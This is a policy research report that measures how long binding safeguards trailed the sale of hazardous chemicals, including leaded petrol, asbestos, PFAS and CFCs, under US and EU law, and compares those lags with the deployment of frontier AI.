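# How long safeguards trail frontier AI deployment, judged against the history of chemical regulation

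## How hazardous chemicals and frontier AI systems come to be regulated

Regulatory lag is the time between a stated starting event, such as a product's first sale or the first credible warning about it, and a stated end event, such as the first binding rule or the end of the product's use. For industrial chemicals, the lag has often been decades. Asbestos went into buildings, and PFAS (persistent synthetic compounds known as "forever chemicals") went into raincoats, food packaging and water supplies, long before governments restricted either. Governments restricted a few other chemicals much sooner. Since 2019, several writers on technology policy have asked whether artificial intelligence is following the slower pattern, in which safeguards come long after wide use.

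Under pre-market control, a company must supply evidence that a product is safe before selling it, while under post-market control it may sell the product until an authority shows that it is harmful. The side that must produce the evidence, and loses if it is insufficient, carries the burden of proof. The main chemical laws of the United States and the European Union initially placed this burden on opposite sides.

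### How a chemical reaches the market

Company chemists usually develop a new industrial chemical because it does something useful, such as repelling water or slowing a fire. The company scales up production and sells the chemical to manufacturers, who put it into paint, cookware or mattresses. Few people who buy a mattress could name the chemicals in it. In *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*, Wilson and Schwarzman (2009) found that buyers in the American market chose chemicals by function, price and performance, and paid very little attention to health effects. Pressure for safety therefore has to come largely from outside the market.

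An authority that wants to restrict a chemical can require a warning label, forbid particular uses or ban production. The US government had few occasions to do any of this before 1976, because its laws dealt with pollution after it had left the factory or with specific uses such as pesticides and food. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over industrial chemicals themselves, from manufacture to disposal. The act excludes pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics and tobacco, among other things, according to *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a summary for Congress (Yen and Bowers, 2021). The same compound can therefore be covered in one use and excluded in another. For example, TSCA covers bisphenol A when a factory turns it into polycarbonate plastic, but not its use in materials that touch food.

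President Gerald Ford promised on signing TSCA that regulators could step in "before it is too late to undo the damage". The original law made that difficult because it controlled chemicals mainly after they reached the market. Gross and Birnbaum (2017) recount in *Regulating toxic chemicals for public and environmental health* that more than 60,000 chemicals already in commerce stayed there on the assumption that they were safe. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk", which it rarely managed to do. New chemicals faced a little more scrutiny, since the maker had to notify the agency before starting production, but the act set no minimum requirement for health data in the notice. The agency had 90 days to respond, and if it did nothing, production could begin, according to *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* by the campaign group Toxic-Free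 Future.

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. According to the EPA's summary, the agency must now make an affirmative finding on the safety of a new chemical before it can enter the market, so a company can no longer start selling one just because the agency hasn't objected. For existing chemicals, Yen and Bowers describe four steps. The EPA picks chemicals for review, sets the scope of each review, evaluates the risk without regard to cost, and then restricts those that present an unreasonable risk. It considers cost only when choosing the restriction. Existing chemicals can stay on sale until the EPA reaches them.

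These rules may change again. In 2026, committees in both houses of Congress released drafts that would amend the act, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026*. By August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates were urging the Senate not to weaken it, according to a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

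The European Union took the other approach with REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, which came into force in June 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company must provide information on the substance's hazards, classification, labelling and possible risks, and generate any missing data. *The REACH Regulation*, a guide from BAuA, the German institute for occupational safety, sums up the principle as "No Data, no Market". REACH also covered chemicals that were already on sale, which TSCA had let through. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the three registration phases ended in 2010, 2013 and 2018, so the last ended eleven years after the regulation took effect.

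Registration requires companies to supply evidence about a chemical, but EU law does not generally require authorisation to use one, according to *Implementation of REACH*, from the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt). Companies need authorisation for "substances of very high concern", which include those that cause cancer or damage reproduction, once the EU has put them on its authorisation list. To get it, a company must prove that it can control the risk or that the benefit to society outweighs the risk. The authorities can still restrict other substances later. A member state, or ECHA at the request of the European Commission, proposes a restriction, two scientific committees give opinions, and the Commission then puts forward the rule.

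A duty to submit data also does not guarantee good data. In its first ten years of checks, ECHA examined 1,350 registration files for substances made or imported in volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year, and found at least one failure to comply in 69% of them. The agency had picked files in which it already suspected gaps, so the share across all files was probably lower. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the broader reform of REACH it had announced in 2020, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, expects at most technical amendments to the annexes.

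### What frontier AI is and how it reaches users

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, unlike narrow systems that do only one, such as ranking job applications. Developers train a frontier model by using computers to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts its training data well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, and they discover many of them only by testing the finished model.

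Deployment is the step at which people start to use the model, and it takes several forms:

- **Public product.** People use the model through an app or website while it runs on computers that the developer controls.
- **Programming interface.** Other companies connect their own software to the model and pay for use. It may then answer questions on an airline's help page without the customer knowing whose model it is.
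- **Downloadable weights.** The developer publishes the parameters of what is then an open-weight model, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter it.
- **Internal use.** The developer's own staff and systems work with the model, sometimes for months before any outsider does.

How a developer deploys a model largely determines how the developer can respond if something goes wrong. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change or withdraw it for every user at once, which no asbestos manufacturer could do with insulation already installed in buildings. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because copies are on machines it has no access to. Regulators and researchers may not know that a developer is using a model internally. A developer can also deploy the same model in several of these ways at different times, so a model may have more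 than one deployment date.

A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from an AI model, and safeguards vary considerably in strength. Technical safeguards act on the model or the software around it. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters on inputs and outputs. These safeguards are fragile on open-weight models, because a user can switch off the filters and train the model to stop refusing.

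Organisational safeguards are procedures a developer imposes on itself, such as testing before release or giving named people the power to delay a launch. Many developers set these out in a voluntary safety framework, a published policy that they can revise themselves. The framework states which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches given levels of capability.

Legal safeguards bind the developer whether it agrees or not. The best-known example, the EU's 2024 AI Act, sets duties according to the level of risk and makes meeting them a condition of access to the EU market. A model may have technical safeguards from its first day on sale but no legal ones for years. Similarly, some chemical companies set exposure limits in their own plants before any government did. The lag between deployment and safeguards therefore depends on which kind of safeguard is measured.

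### Who has compared AI with chemicals

The earliest of the well-known comparisons comes from Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard. He likened machine learning to asbestos in a remark published in June 2019 by Harvard's institute for the study of the internet, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), because it turns up everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it, and any latent ill effects may emerge only when it is too late to remove it all. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) later reported that he had applied the comparison to health care, where AI could resemble asbestos if "done wrong". The concern was that image-analysis software is easy to fool. MIT students had altered a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's software then classified it as guacamole with 100% confidence.

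By 2023, when The Harvard Crimson interviewed him for *Fifteen Questions*, Zittrain was speaking of large language models. He stressed their usefulness as much as the difficulty of retrofitting them, adding "I say this as an optimist." His claim is about how hard deployment is to reverse, and he does not assert that AI has done, or will do, harm on the scale of asbestos. The claim also fits some forms of deployment better than others. A developer can repair a model on its own servers far more easily than a builder can strip out insulation, although hospitals and airlines that have reorganised their work around the model may find it just as hard to give up.

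*AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, an essay in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, centres on dependence. Synthetic plastics began in the late 1860s as a replacement for the ivory in billiard balls, and output quadrupled during the Second World War. By 1972, when scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea, whole industries relied on the material. The American response remains piecemeal, and the EPA's 2024 national strategy on plastic pollution is not binding. The essay argues that AI is spreading in a similar way, and that consumers can hardly steer the market by their choices because almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI. It recommends a risk-based law modelled on the EU's, public education (partly through libraries), and systematic foresight in each sector while there is still time. It acknowledges that the need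 for rigorous enforcement is a weakness of risk-based law.

The AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen develops the comparison furthest in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* Bogen starts with PFAS, the "forever chemicals" of the title. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont realised that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public science took decades to catch up. Some harms from AI may also build up at a "low dose". For example, when a system repeatedly ranks certain job candidates slightly lower, the damage is much harder to see than an outright rejection.

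Most of the essay concerns how governments measure risk. In the 1970s, US agencies drew very different estimates from the same studies because each used its own statistical assumptions. The National Research Council responded in 1983 with a report that specialists call the Red Book, which separated risk assessment (how great the harm is, and how certain we are) from risk management (what to do about it). It divided assessment into four stages: identifying the hazard, working out how the harm varies with the dose, estimating people's exposure, and combining these into a description of the risk. When officials merge assessment with management, policy goals can distort the findings, and political choices can be mistaken for scientific conclusions.

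Bogen sees the same danger in AI. When a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much the choice of test determined the result. The Red Book did not end the disputes over chemicals, because scientists must still make assumptions about the effects of doses too low to study directly, and the choice of assumption can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. Bogen concludes that AI policy should keep assessment and management separate, and that public-interest groups should invest in measurement methods before industry sets the defaults. Bogen also warns against letting the difficulty of measuring frontier models delay action on narrower systems that already harm people.

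Bogen also names limits to the comparison. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor adjustment can change how safe one is. Unlike limiting a solvent, restricting a system that produces text and images also affects free expression. The point about numbers is weaker than it looks, since Wilson and Schwarzman counted about 20,000 new substances entering American commerce in the three decades after 1976. The point about adjustment is stronger because a molecule's toxicity doesn't change, so evidence about it remains useful, while a safety test of an AI model may describe a version that the developer has since replaced.

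The harms of asbestos, plastics and PFAS came to light after these products had spread widely, so choosing them as the comparison already assumes a long delay. None of these writers compares the chemical and AI records date by date or asks why regulators limited some chemicals much sooner. They leave open how long the gap was between deployment or early warning and a binding rule, for both chemicals and frontier AI, and what shortened it in the cases where it was short.

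## How to measure a regulatory lag and test what shortened it

For most products, a regulatory lag has several plausible start and end dates, so two people's estimates for the same chemical can differ by decades. A critic of regulators can measure from the first private letter of concern until the last country stops using the product, while a defender can measure from when scientists agreed on the cause to the first rule.

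### The dates to record

To avoid choosing dates that suit the argument, it helps to write down all of them before picking a pair. For a harmful product there are seven main ones, listed here in their usual order:

1. **First sale.** The product goes on the market in a stated territory.
2. **Private knowledge of harm.** The maker or a government office has credible evidence that the public has not seen.
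3. **Published early warning.** A credible warning reaches the press or the scientific literature.
4. **Established cause.** Most specialists accept that the product causes the harm.
5. **First binding rule.** A government sets an enforceable limit because of that harm. Advice and voluntary promises do not count.
6. **End of use in one country.** New production or sale stops there, apart from minor exemptions.
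7. **Worldwide end.** The last country stops.

Real cases often don't follow this order. Chemists may warn a company before it sells anything, and a government may act before scientists have settled the cause.

The fourth date is the hardest to determine, because people differ on how much proof they want. Andersen and Clubb point out in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* that research seldom turns ignorance into indisputable proof. Scientists usually understand a core set of links well and the surrounding links less well, and early warnings tend to come from the surrounding links. It is therefore safer to record which body accepted the cause, and when, than to look for a single moment of agreement.

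Andersen and Clubb were writing for the European Environment Agency (EEA), which supplies the EU with information for environmental policy. The agency had already tried to make such histories comparable. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the editors gave the writers of 14 case studies the same four questions:

- When did the first credible scientific warning of potential harm appear?
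- What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, to reduce the risk, and when?
- What costs and benefits followed, for whom and over what period?
- What lessons can help with future decisions?

The dates come from the answers on warnings and actions. The answers on costs matter too, since a long delay over a trivial hazard does little damage. The editors also wanted conclusions based on what people could have known at the time.

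All 14 cases concern hazards that governments once thought harmless. The editors also looked for false alarms, meaning restrictions based on warnings that later proved unfounded. They asked industry representatives for examples and were referred to an American publication with about 25, but the people who recommended it did not accept an offer to present the best half-dozen. Such a collection can show how long governments took to act on correct warnings, but not how often early warnings are correct, which an official assessing a new warning would want to know.

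Part of any lag also has little to do with officials, because harm takes time to appear. Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025), in *Time lags in environmental governance*, reviewed 101 publications and sorted the delays along a chain of five stages: the economic or social driver, the pressure it puts on the environment, the state of the environment, the impact on people or nature, and society's response. They distinguish four kinds of lag between these stages:

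- **Driver lag** runs from a change in demand to the change in pollution or resource use that follows.
- **Ecosystem lag** is nature's own delay. The "initial" part runs from the start of the pollution to visible harm, and the "feedback" part from a cut in pollution to recovery.
- **Response lag** runs from visible harm to a policy.
- **Implementation lag** runs from the policy to its effects on the other stages.

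Different delays need different remedies. Officials can shorten the response lag by acting faster, but if they wait for visible harm, they still can't act until the initial ecosystem lag has passed. Hocherman and colleagues describe the precautionary principle as a way to avoid that wait, since regulators respond to the pollution instead of the damage. They give the EU's REACH regulation as an example.

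They also cite United Nations figures that divide the lag differently, into the time from the first scientific warning to confidence about the cause, and the time from effective policy in one country to global action. This division omits any years when scientists are confident but no country has acted. It also omits "unseen science," a term Hocherman and colleagues borrow from earlier work on PFAS for knowledge kept from the public and other specialists.

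### A worked example: leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting their fuel too early. The first warnings came before the product went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", according to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the EEA's 2013 sequel. Sales began in February 1923, according to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's 2005 history of the additive.

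Seven workers who made the petrol additive tetraethyl lead died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, but nobody outside the companies connected the deaths. In late October 1924, five men died within a week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, some after hallucinating so violently that colleagues had to restrain them. The story reached the front pages, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told reporters that tetraethyl lead was among the most dangerous things in the country. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The total death toll is uncertain. Needleman and Gee count a dozen or so deaths, while Kovarik counts at least 19.

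The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925. (Needleman and Gee date it to 24 May and Kovarik to 20 May. Kovarik is probably right, because he cites a newspaper report from the 21st.) Several medical experts argued that the companies should have to show the fuel was safe, while the companies stressed its value to industry and the lack of evidence that it harmed the public. The makers suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated.

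The committee had about seven months and studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause poisoning and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum dose of additive per gallon, which the manufacturer accepted voluntarily, but the Service never ran the long-term studies. For the next 40 years the industry paid for nearly all the research, much of it by the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, who held that the public's exposure was harmless.

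In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people carried far more lead than was natural, and a Senate committee held hearings the next year. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in exhaust fumes. GM planned to make these cuts with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead.

The EPA issued two sets of rules. One required many filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, so that drivers would not damage their catalytic converters. The other limited lead in all petrol to protect health. When oil companies challenged the unleaded rule, Judge J. Skelly Wright noted that the health limits were separate. The EPA (1973) set out these limits in its press release of 28 November. They would lower the average lead content from 1.7 grams per gallon in July 1975 to 0.6 grams in July 1978.

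The additive makers sued, and in late 1974 a three-judge panel threw out the health limits before the first one took effect. The majority held that the agency had applied the wrong legal standard and in any case had too little evidence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*. The full court voted 6–3 to rehear the case and restored the limits in March 1976. It held that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm.

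The US then removed lead from petrol in stages. The EPA (1985) cut the limit from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, effective January 1986. A ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles followed on 1 January 1996, and a Federal Register notice from the EPA (1996) put the maximum at 0.05 grams of lead per gallon. Aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats could still use leaded fuel.

New Zealand started later. In 1974, when a government advisory council called for reductions, the country's petrol contained 0.84 grams of lead per litre, the highest level in the world. Officials wanted to survey lead in people's blood first. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) recounts that a newly elected government promised unleaded petrol in 1984. The phase-out began in 1986, and sales of leaded petrol ended after 30 September 1996.

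Many poorer countries took longer still. In 2002, 117 countries were using leaded petrol, according to the UN Environment Programme's release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Algeria was the last to stop. Its filling stations ended sales in July 2021, a date also given in UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’*.

### How far the answer moves

The table shows the lag in years for 15 pairs of dates. "Established cause" has two rows because it is debatable which date to use. Patterson's 1965 paper was about how much lead people carried, while a 1979 study by Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs.

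| Starting event | First US health limits (November 1973) | US road-fuel ban (January 1996) | Worldwide end (July 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning (October 1922) | 51 | 73 | 99 |
| First sale (February 1923) | 51 | 73 | 98 |
| Published warning (October 1924) | 49 | 71 | 97 |
| Established cause, if Patterson (1965) | 8 | 30 | 56 |
| Established cause, if Needleman (1979) | −5 | 17 | 42 |

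The results range from 99 years to about minus five, because the government limited lead about five years before Needleman's study appeared. The choice among the three earliest starting events makes little difference, because they fall within two years of one another. The date when the cause was established matters a great deal and depends most on judgement. In 1988, a report for Britain's Medical Research Council still found it impossible to conclude that lead at the urban levels of the time was "definitely harmful". By that standard, Britain had been restricting lead for years before anyone established that it caused harm at those levels.

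The first binding rule is nearly as hard to date. In the places that banned sales in 1924, the lag from first sale was under two years, since the bans were enforceable and concerned health. But the bans did not last, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. The requirement to stock unleaded petrol does not qualify, because it protected catalytic converters rather than health. The health limits of 1973 do qualify, but a reader who counts only rules that have survived in court would use 1976 and get 53 years from first sale. The European date is also ambiguous, because the European Community adopted a limit of 0.4 grams per litre in a 1978 directive, but Andersen and Clubb date the limit to 1981. It is best to name the territory and say whether the date is when the rule was adopted or when it took legal effect.

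End dates can also mislead because most of the exposure may stop long before the last sale. The lead content of American petrol fell by more than 98% between 1970 and 1986, and in 1995 leaded fuel made up only 0.6% of sales. The final decade before the ban therefore lengthens the lag by ten years, although little lead was emitted during it. Similarly, only six countries still allowed leaded petrol in January 2011, so the last ten years of the worldwide figure reflect only a few countries. UNEP's statement that most rich countries had "prohibited" leaded petrol by the 1980s seems to refer to restrictions rather than bans, since the American and New Zealand bans date from 1996 and the EU's from 2000.

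Comparisons between countries also depend on which dates are used. Wilson and Horrocks put New Zealand 14 years behind the United States, counting from the first American rules, which they date to 1972, to the start of New Zealand's phase-out in 1986. Measured by the end of sales, New Zealand was only nine months behind, because its phase-out took ten years and the American one took about twenty.

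The best pair of dates depends on the purpose. To judge how quickly a government acts on public evidence, it is usually best to measure from the published warning to the first lasting rule, which gives 49 years here. To judge how long people were exposed, it is better to measure from first sale to end of use. An agency may prefer to count from when it became involved. In a press release, the EPA (1996) described the ban as the end of a 25-year effort, which is accurate for the agency but leaves out the first 48 years of sales.

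When a product's regulatory lag has not ended, as with frontier AI, the figure so far is only a minimum, and comparing it with a completed lag makes the newer product look well regulated. It is fairer to compare the two products at the same age. In its first three years on sale, leaded petrol had caused deaths and prompted local bans, a national conference and an expert inquiry, but a lasting rule took almost another half-century.

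### Testing what shortened a lag

Over 50 years a great deal happens, and it is tempting to credit whatever came just before the rule. Four questions help to separate a likely cause from a coincidence:

1. Did it precede the rule?
2. Did comparable cases or countries without it take longer?
3. What condition did it rely on?
4. Does frontier AI meet that condition?

Timing alone rules out some possible causes. Needleman's 1979 study cannot explain the 1973 limits, though it may well have helped bring about the much stricter 1985 limit. By then, economists could convert lost IQ points into lost earnings, and Andersen and Clubb credit that analysis with persuading the Reagan administration. New Zealand's main studies of lead and child health came out in 1988, two years after the phase-out began, so they cannot have caused it to start, though they may have helped it finish sooner. Wilson and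 Horrocks count the eight years from those studies to the end of sales as a sign of slow policy.

Coming before a rule is also not enough to show that an event caused it. The local bans followed the 1924 deaths by days, so the deaths are a very plausible cause. The national limits came 49 years after the deaths, so something else was plainly needed to bring them about.

Comparing how different countries regulated the same chemical helps test what shortened a lag. Lead harms children's brains in the same way everywhere, so differences in toxicity cannot explain why one government acted before another. Germany and Britain make a useful pair because both decided in 1971 to cut lead in petrol on scientific advice, without much public pressure. Germany set a limit of 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976. Britain planned to reach 0.4 grams by 1976, postponed it, and did not choose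 0.15 grams until 1981. In a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter, the policy analyst Nigel Haigh suggests that Britain's slower pace may have had to do with Europe's largest lead additive plant being there.

New Zealand's experience fits that suggestion, since Wilson and Horrocks blame much of its delay on lobbying by Associated Octel, which made the additive in Britain. But the countries differed in other ways. German newspapers were covering the dangers of leaded petrol in the 1960s, when British ones were more concerned with smog. New Zealand had a single oil refinery, which needed rebuilding, and a health department with no specialists in environmental epidemiology. With three countries and at least four possible explanations, the comparison makes industry influence a more likely cause but doesn't prove it. A country that acted early despite having a large additive plant would be strong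 evidence against that explanation.

A late date can also reflect someone else's law, because countries do not decide independently. Germany's limits pushed the European Community to set its own, and the resulting directive stopped members from requiring less than 0.15 grams per litre, so Britain could not simply have ordered lead-free petrol in 1981. European trade rules also prevented Germany from banning leaded petrol in 1984, so it used taxes to make unleaded petrol cheaper.

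Such comparisons help clarify the catalytic converter's role in the phase-out of leaded petrol. Converters were evidently not necessary for a first limit on lead, but they seem to have mattered a great deal for eliminating it. Germany and Britain both decided to cut lead in 1971, well before Germany turned to converters in the 1980s. Germany then kept its limit at 0.15 grams for eight years and introduced unleaded petrol in 1984, when it wanted converters to reduce the air pollution that was killing its forests. From the American record alone, converters would look like the reason for the whole phase-out.

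When several causes occur together, a single case is not enough to separate their effects. In April 1983 a British royal commission recommended lead-free petrol for all new cars. After a well-funded public campaign, and with an election close, the government accepted the recommendation within half an hour. The European Commission at first reacted negatively. Germany then came to support the same policy for a different reason, concern about its forests, and the Community agreed on it in 1985. Haigh calls the timing "pure chance" and thinks the directive might have failed or taken longer if either country's concern had been absent. He also wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a catalytic converter that tolerated lead. EPA medical staff had worried about the same possibility in the 1970s, so they pressed for a separate limit based on health.

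The American limits of 1973 present the same difficulty. Within about eight years, Patterson published his evidence, the Senate held hearings, Congress passed a new statute, the government funded research, and carmakers came to need unleaded fuel for catalytic converters. The statute let the EPA restrict a fuel either because it harmed health or because it damaged emission controls, so officials did not legally need the converter to justify the health limits. It is unclear whether they would have won the political fight without it. Hocherman and colleagues similarly find that causes of delay, such as industry opposition and scientific uncertainty, reinforce one another.

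The converter's influence also depended on an unusual condition, which was that a powerful industry had its own reason to want lead gone. Carmakers needed the converter to comply with the law, and lead spoiled it. GM was free to oppose lead because it had sold its share of the additive business in 1962. Frontier AI may meet this condition for some failures. For example, a bank cannot easily use a model that leaks its customers' data, so it has a commercial reason to demand a safer one. The condition is much less likely to hold when the harm falls on outsiders, because a model that also helps a stranger plan a cyberattack still works perfectly well for the bank.

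## How long harmful chemicals stayed in use

For nine well-known harmful chemicals, the median time to the first binding rule was 21 years from the first credible warning and 46 years from first sale. Governments restricted two of the nine within four years of a warning but took 66 years to restrict another.

### Nine chemicals compared

The lag for leaded petrol varies by decades depending on which dates are used, so a comparison needs to choose dates the same way for every chemical. In the table below, the early warning may be published or internal. The first binding rule is the earliest known one from a national government or the EU. End of use refers to the United States unless the table names another place. Dates in brackets are alternatives to the main date.

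Besides asbestos and PFAS, the table covers PCBs, which insulated electrical transformers, and CFCs, which cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays but damaged the ozone layer. DDT is an insecticide, benzene is a solvent and a component of petrol, and vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic. Tributyltin kept barnacles off ships' hulls. Mercury here mostly means methylmercury, the compound that poisoned people who ate fish from Minamata Bay in Japan.

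| Chemical | First sale | Early warning | First binding rule | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 (1906) | 1931, Britain | 1997, France |
| PCBs | 1929 | 1937 | 1972, Sweden | 1979 |
| CFCs | about 1930 | 1974 | 1978, US, Canada and Norway | 1996 |
| DDT | 1942 | 1949 | 1970, Sweden (1968, Hungary) | 1972 |
| Mercury | antiquity | 1956 (1957) | 1966, Sweden | not ended |
| Benzene | 1849 | 1897 | 1963, Italy | not ended |
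| Vinyl chloride | about 1930 | 1970 (1949) | 1974, US | not ended |
| Tributyltin | 1960s | about 1970 | 1982, France | 2008, worldwide |
| PFAS | about 1946 | 1961 (late 1960s) | 2006, EU (2002, US) | not ended |

The *Global Sustainable Development Report* (2015), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), gives the dates of the warnings for PCBs and DDT and of the first rules for PCBs, CFCs and DDT. For asbestos, the European Environment Agency (EEA) dates the first clear warning to 1898, while UN DESA starts with a 1906 French report on 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The dates for the CFC warning (1974) and the official recognition of Minamata disease (1956) also come from the EEA.

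The tributyltin dates come from *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026), a review of seven decades of chemical damage to wildlife. France acted in 1982, more than a decade after the first reports of harm, which puts those reports at about 1970. A worldwide ban took effect between 2003 and 2008. The review also gives 1972 as the year the United States banned most farm uses of DDT, with exemptions for public health.

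The other dates are when the events happened. Large-scale asbestos mining began in Quebec in 1879, and Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931. Sweden banned methylmercury and similar compounds as seed dressings in 1966. Doctors described severe blood disease in workers exposed to benzene in 1897, and Italy restricted benzene in glues and solvents in 1963, though an earlier rule may exist elsewhere. A 1949 report described liver damage in workers exposed to vinyl chloride, and the first report of tumours in exposed rats came in 1970.

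The PFAS row starts from the finding about rats' livers that DuPont did not disclose. The EU restricted PFOS, one member of the family, in 2006. In 2002, the United States had already required companies to notify the EPA before starting new uses of PFOS and related chemicals, which was binding but much weaker than the EU restriction.

The next table turns the main dates into lags. A plus sign marks a lag that was still running in 2026.

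| Chemical | First sale to warning | Warning to first rule | First sale to first rule | Warning to end of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 19 | 33 | 52 | 99 |
| PCBs | 8 | 35 | 43 | 42 |
| CFCs | 44 | 4 | 48 | 22 |
| DDT | 7 | 21 | 28 | 23 |
| Mercury | – | 10 | – | 70+ |
| Benzene | 48 | 66 | 114 | 129+ |
| Vinyl chloride | 40 | 4 | 44 | 56+ |
| Tributyltin | about 5 | 12 | about 17 | 38 |
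| PFAS | 15 | 45 | 60 | 65+ |
| **Median** | **17** | **21** | **46** | **at least 56** |
| **Range** | **5–48** | **4–66** | **17–114** | **22–129+** |

Of the nine lags from warning to rule, the middle five range from 10 to 35 years. The choice between rival dates greatly affects the lags for individual chemicals, but the median stays between 19 and 25 years. With only nine cases, though, adding or dropping two or three chemicals could move the median by a decade.

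CFCs tie for the shortest lag, at four years, if one counts from the warning. But the EEA dates the CFC industry to the 1930s, so people had been making and releasing the gases for more than 40 years before anyone published the warning. Counted from first sale, the lag for CFCs is the fifth shortest of the eight, slightly longer than the median. The four-year lag measures how quickly governments responded, not how much of the gases had escaped by then.

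In many cases, the first rule was also narrow. The 1978 rules on CFCs covered aerosol sprays but not refrigerators. Britain's 1931 regulations applied to factories that made asbestos goods, not to the builders and shipyard workers who later cut and fitted them. People can therefore wait a long time for effective protection even when the first rule comes quickly, as happened with asbestos.

### The United Nations figures

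Hocherman and colleagues cite longer lags, measured from the first scientific publication to global action: 13 years for the ozone layer and 55 to 58 years for PCBs, DDT and mercury. The figures come from UN DESA's 2015 report, whose endnotes give the dates used.

| Issue | Early warning | Scientific confidence | First national action listed | Global agreement | Warning to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
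| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1976 | 1978 | 1987 | 13 |
| DDT | 1949 | 1962 | 1970 | 2004 | 55 |
| Mercury | 1957 | 1968 | 2004 | 2013 | 56 |
| PCBs | 1937 | 1969 | 1972 | 1995 | 58 |
| Asbestos | 1906 | 1930 | 1970 | 2004 | 98 |

UN Environment Programme staff compiled these dates with David Gee, who started the EEA's *Late lessons* project. They relied largely on the project's two volumes, so the dates are not an independent check on the EEA's histories.

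The end dates also differ in kind. The ozone lag ends when countries signed the Montreal Protocol, and the DDT lag ends when the Stockholm Convention came into force, three years after its adoption. The PCB lag ends with the Washington Declaration, a non-binding commitment by governments to a programme of action. If every lag ends at entry into force, the lags are 15 years for ozone, 55 for DDT, 60 for mercury and 67 for PCBs, and ozone's is still by far the shortest.

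The Montreal Protocol's speed advantage over the bans on DDT and PCBs mostly disappears when the count starts at first sale. The protocol came 57 years after CFCs went on sale in about 1930, compared with 62 years for DDT and 66 for PCBs, using the UN's end dates.

The asbestos agreement is much weaker than the others. In 2004 the Rotterdam Convention, which requires exporters to obtain the importing country's consent, covered five types of asbestos, which together made up about 10% of all asbestos. It did not cover chrysotile, the main type, and in 2011 governments failed for the third time to agree on adding it.

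Some of the UN's dates for first national action are also too late. Its asbestos timeline starts with American air pollution law in 1970 and omits the British regulations of 1931. For mercury, the UN lists action by Britain's Food Standards Agency in 2004, 38 years after Sweden banned mercury seed dressings. The largest discrepancy is for climate change. UN DESA's text starts with a calculation by the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius in 1897, but its endnote starts with a warning in 1987. The lag to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol is therefore 100 years by the text and 10 years by the endnote.

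When the British and Swedish rules are counted, the first binding rule came within eight years of scientific confidence in all five cases, and for mercury it came two years before. Most of the delay came before scientists were confident or after the first rule was in place. Scientists took between two and 32 years to go from a warning to confidence, and countries took between nine and 73 years to go from the first national rule to a global agreement.

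That pattern deserves some caution, because the people who compiled the dates knew when governments had acted and may have dated "confidence" close to that action. For DDT, they used the publication date of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which brought the evidence to the public but did not settle the question.

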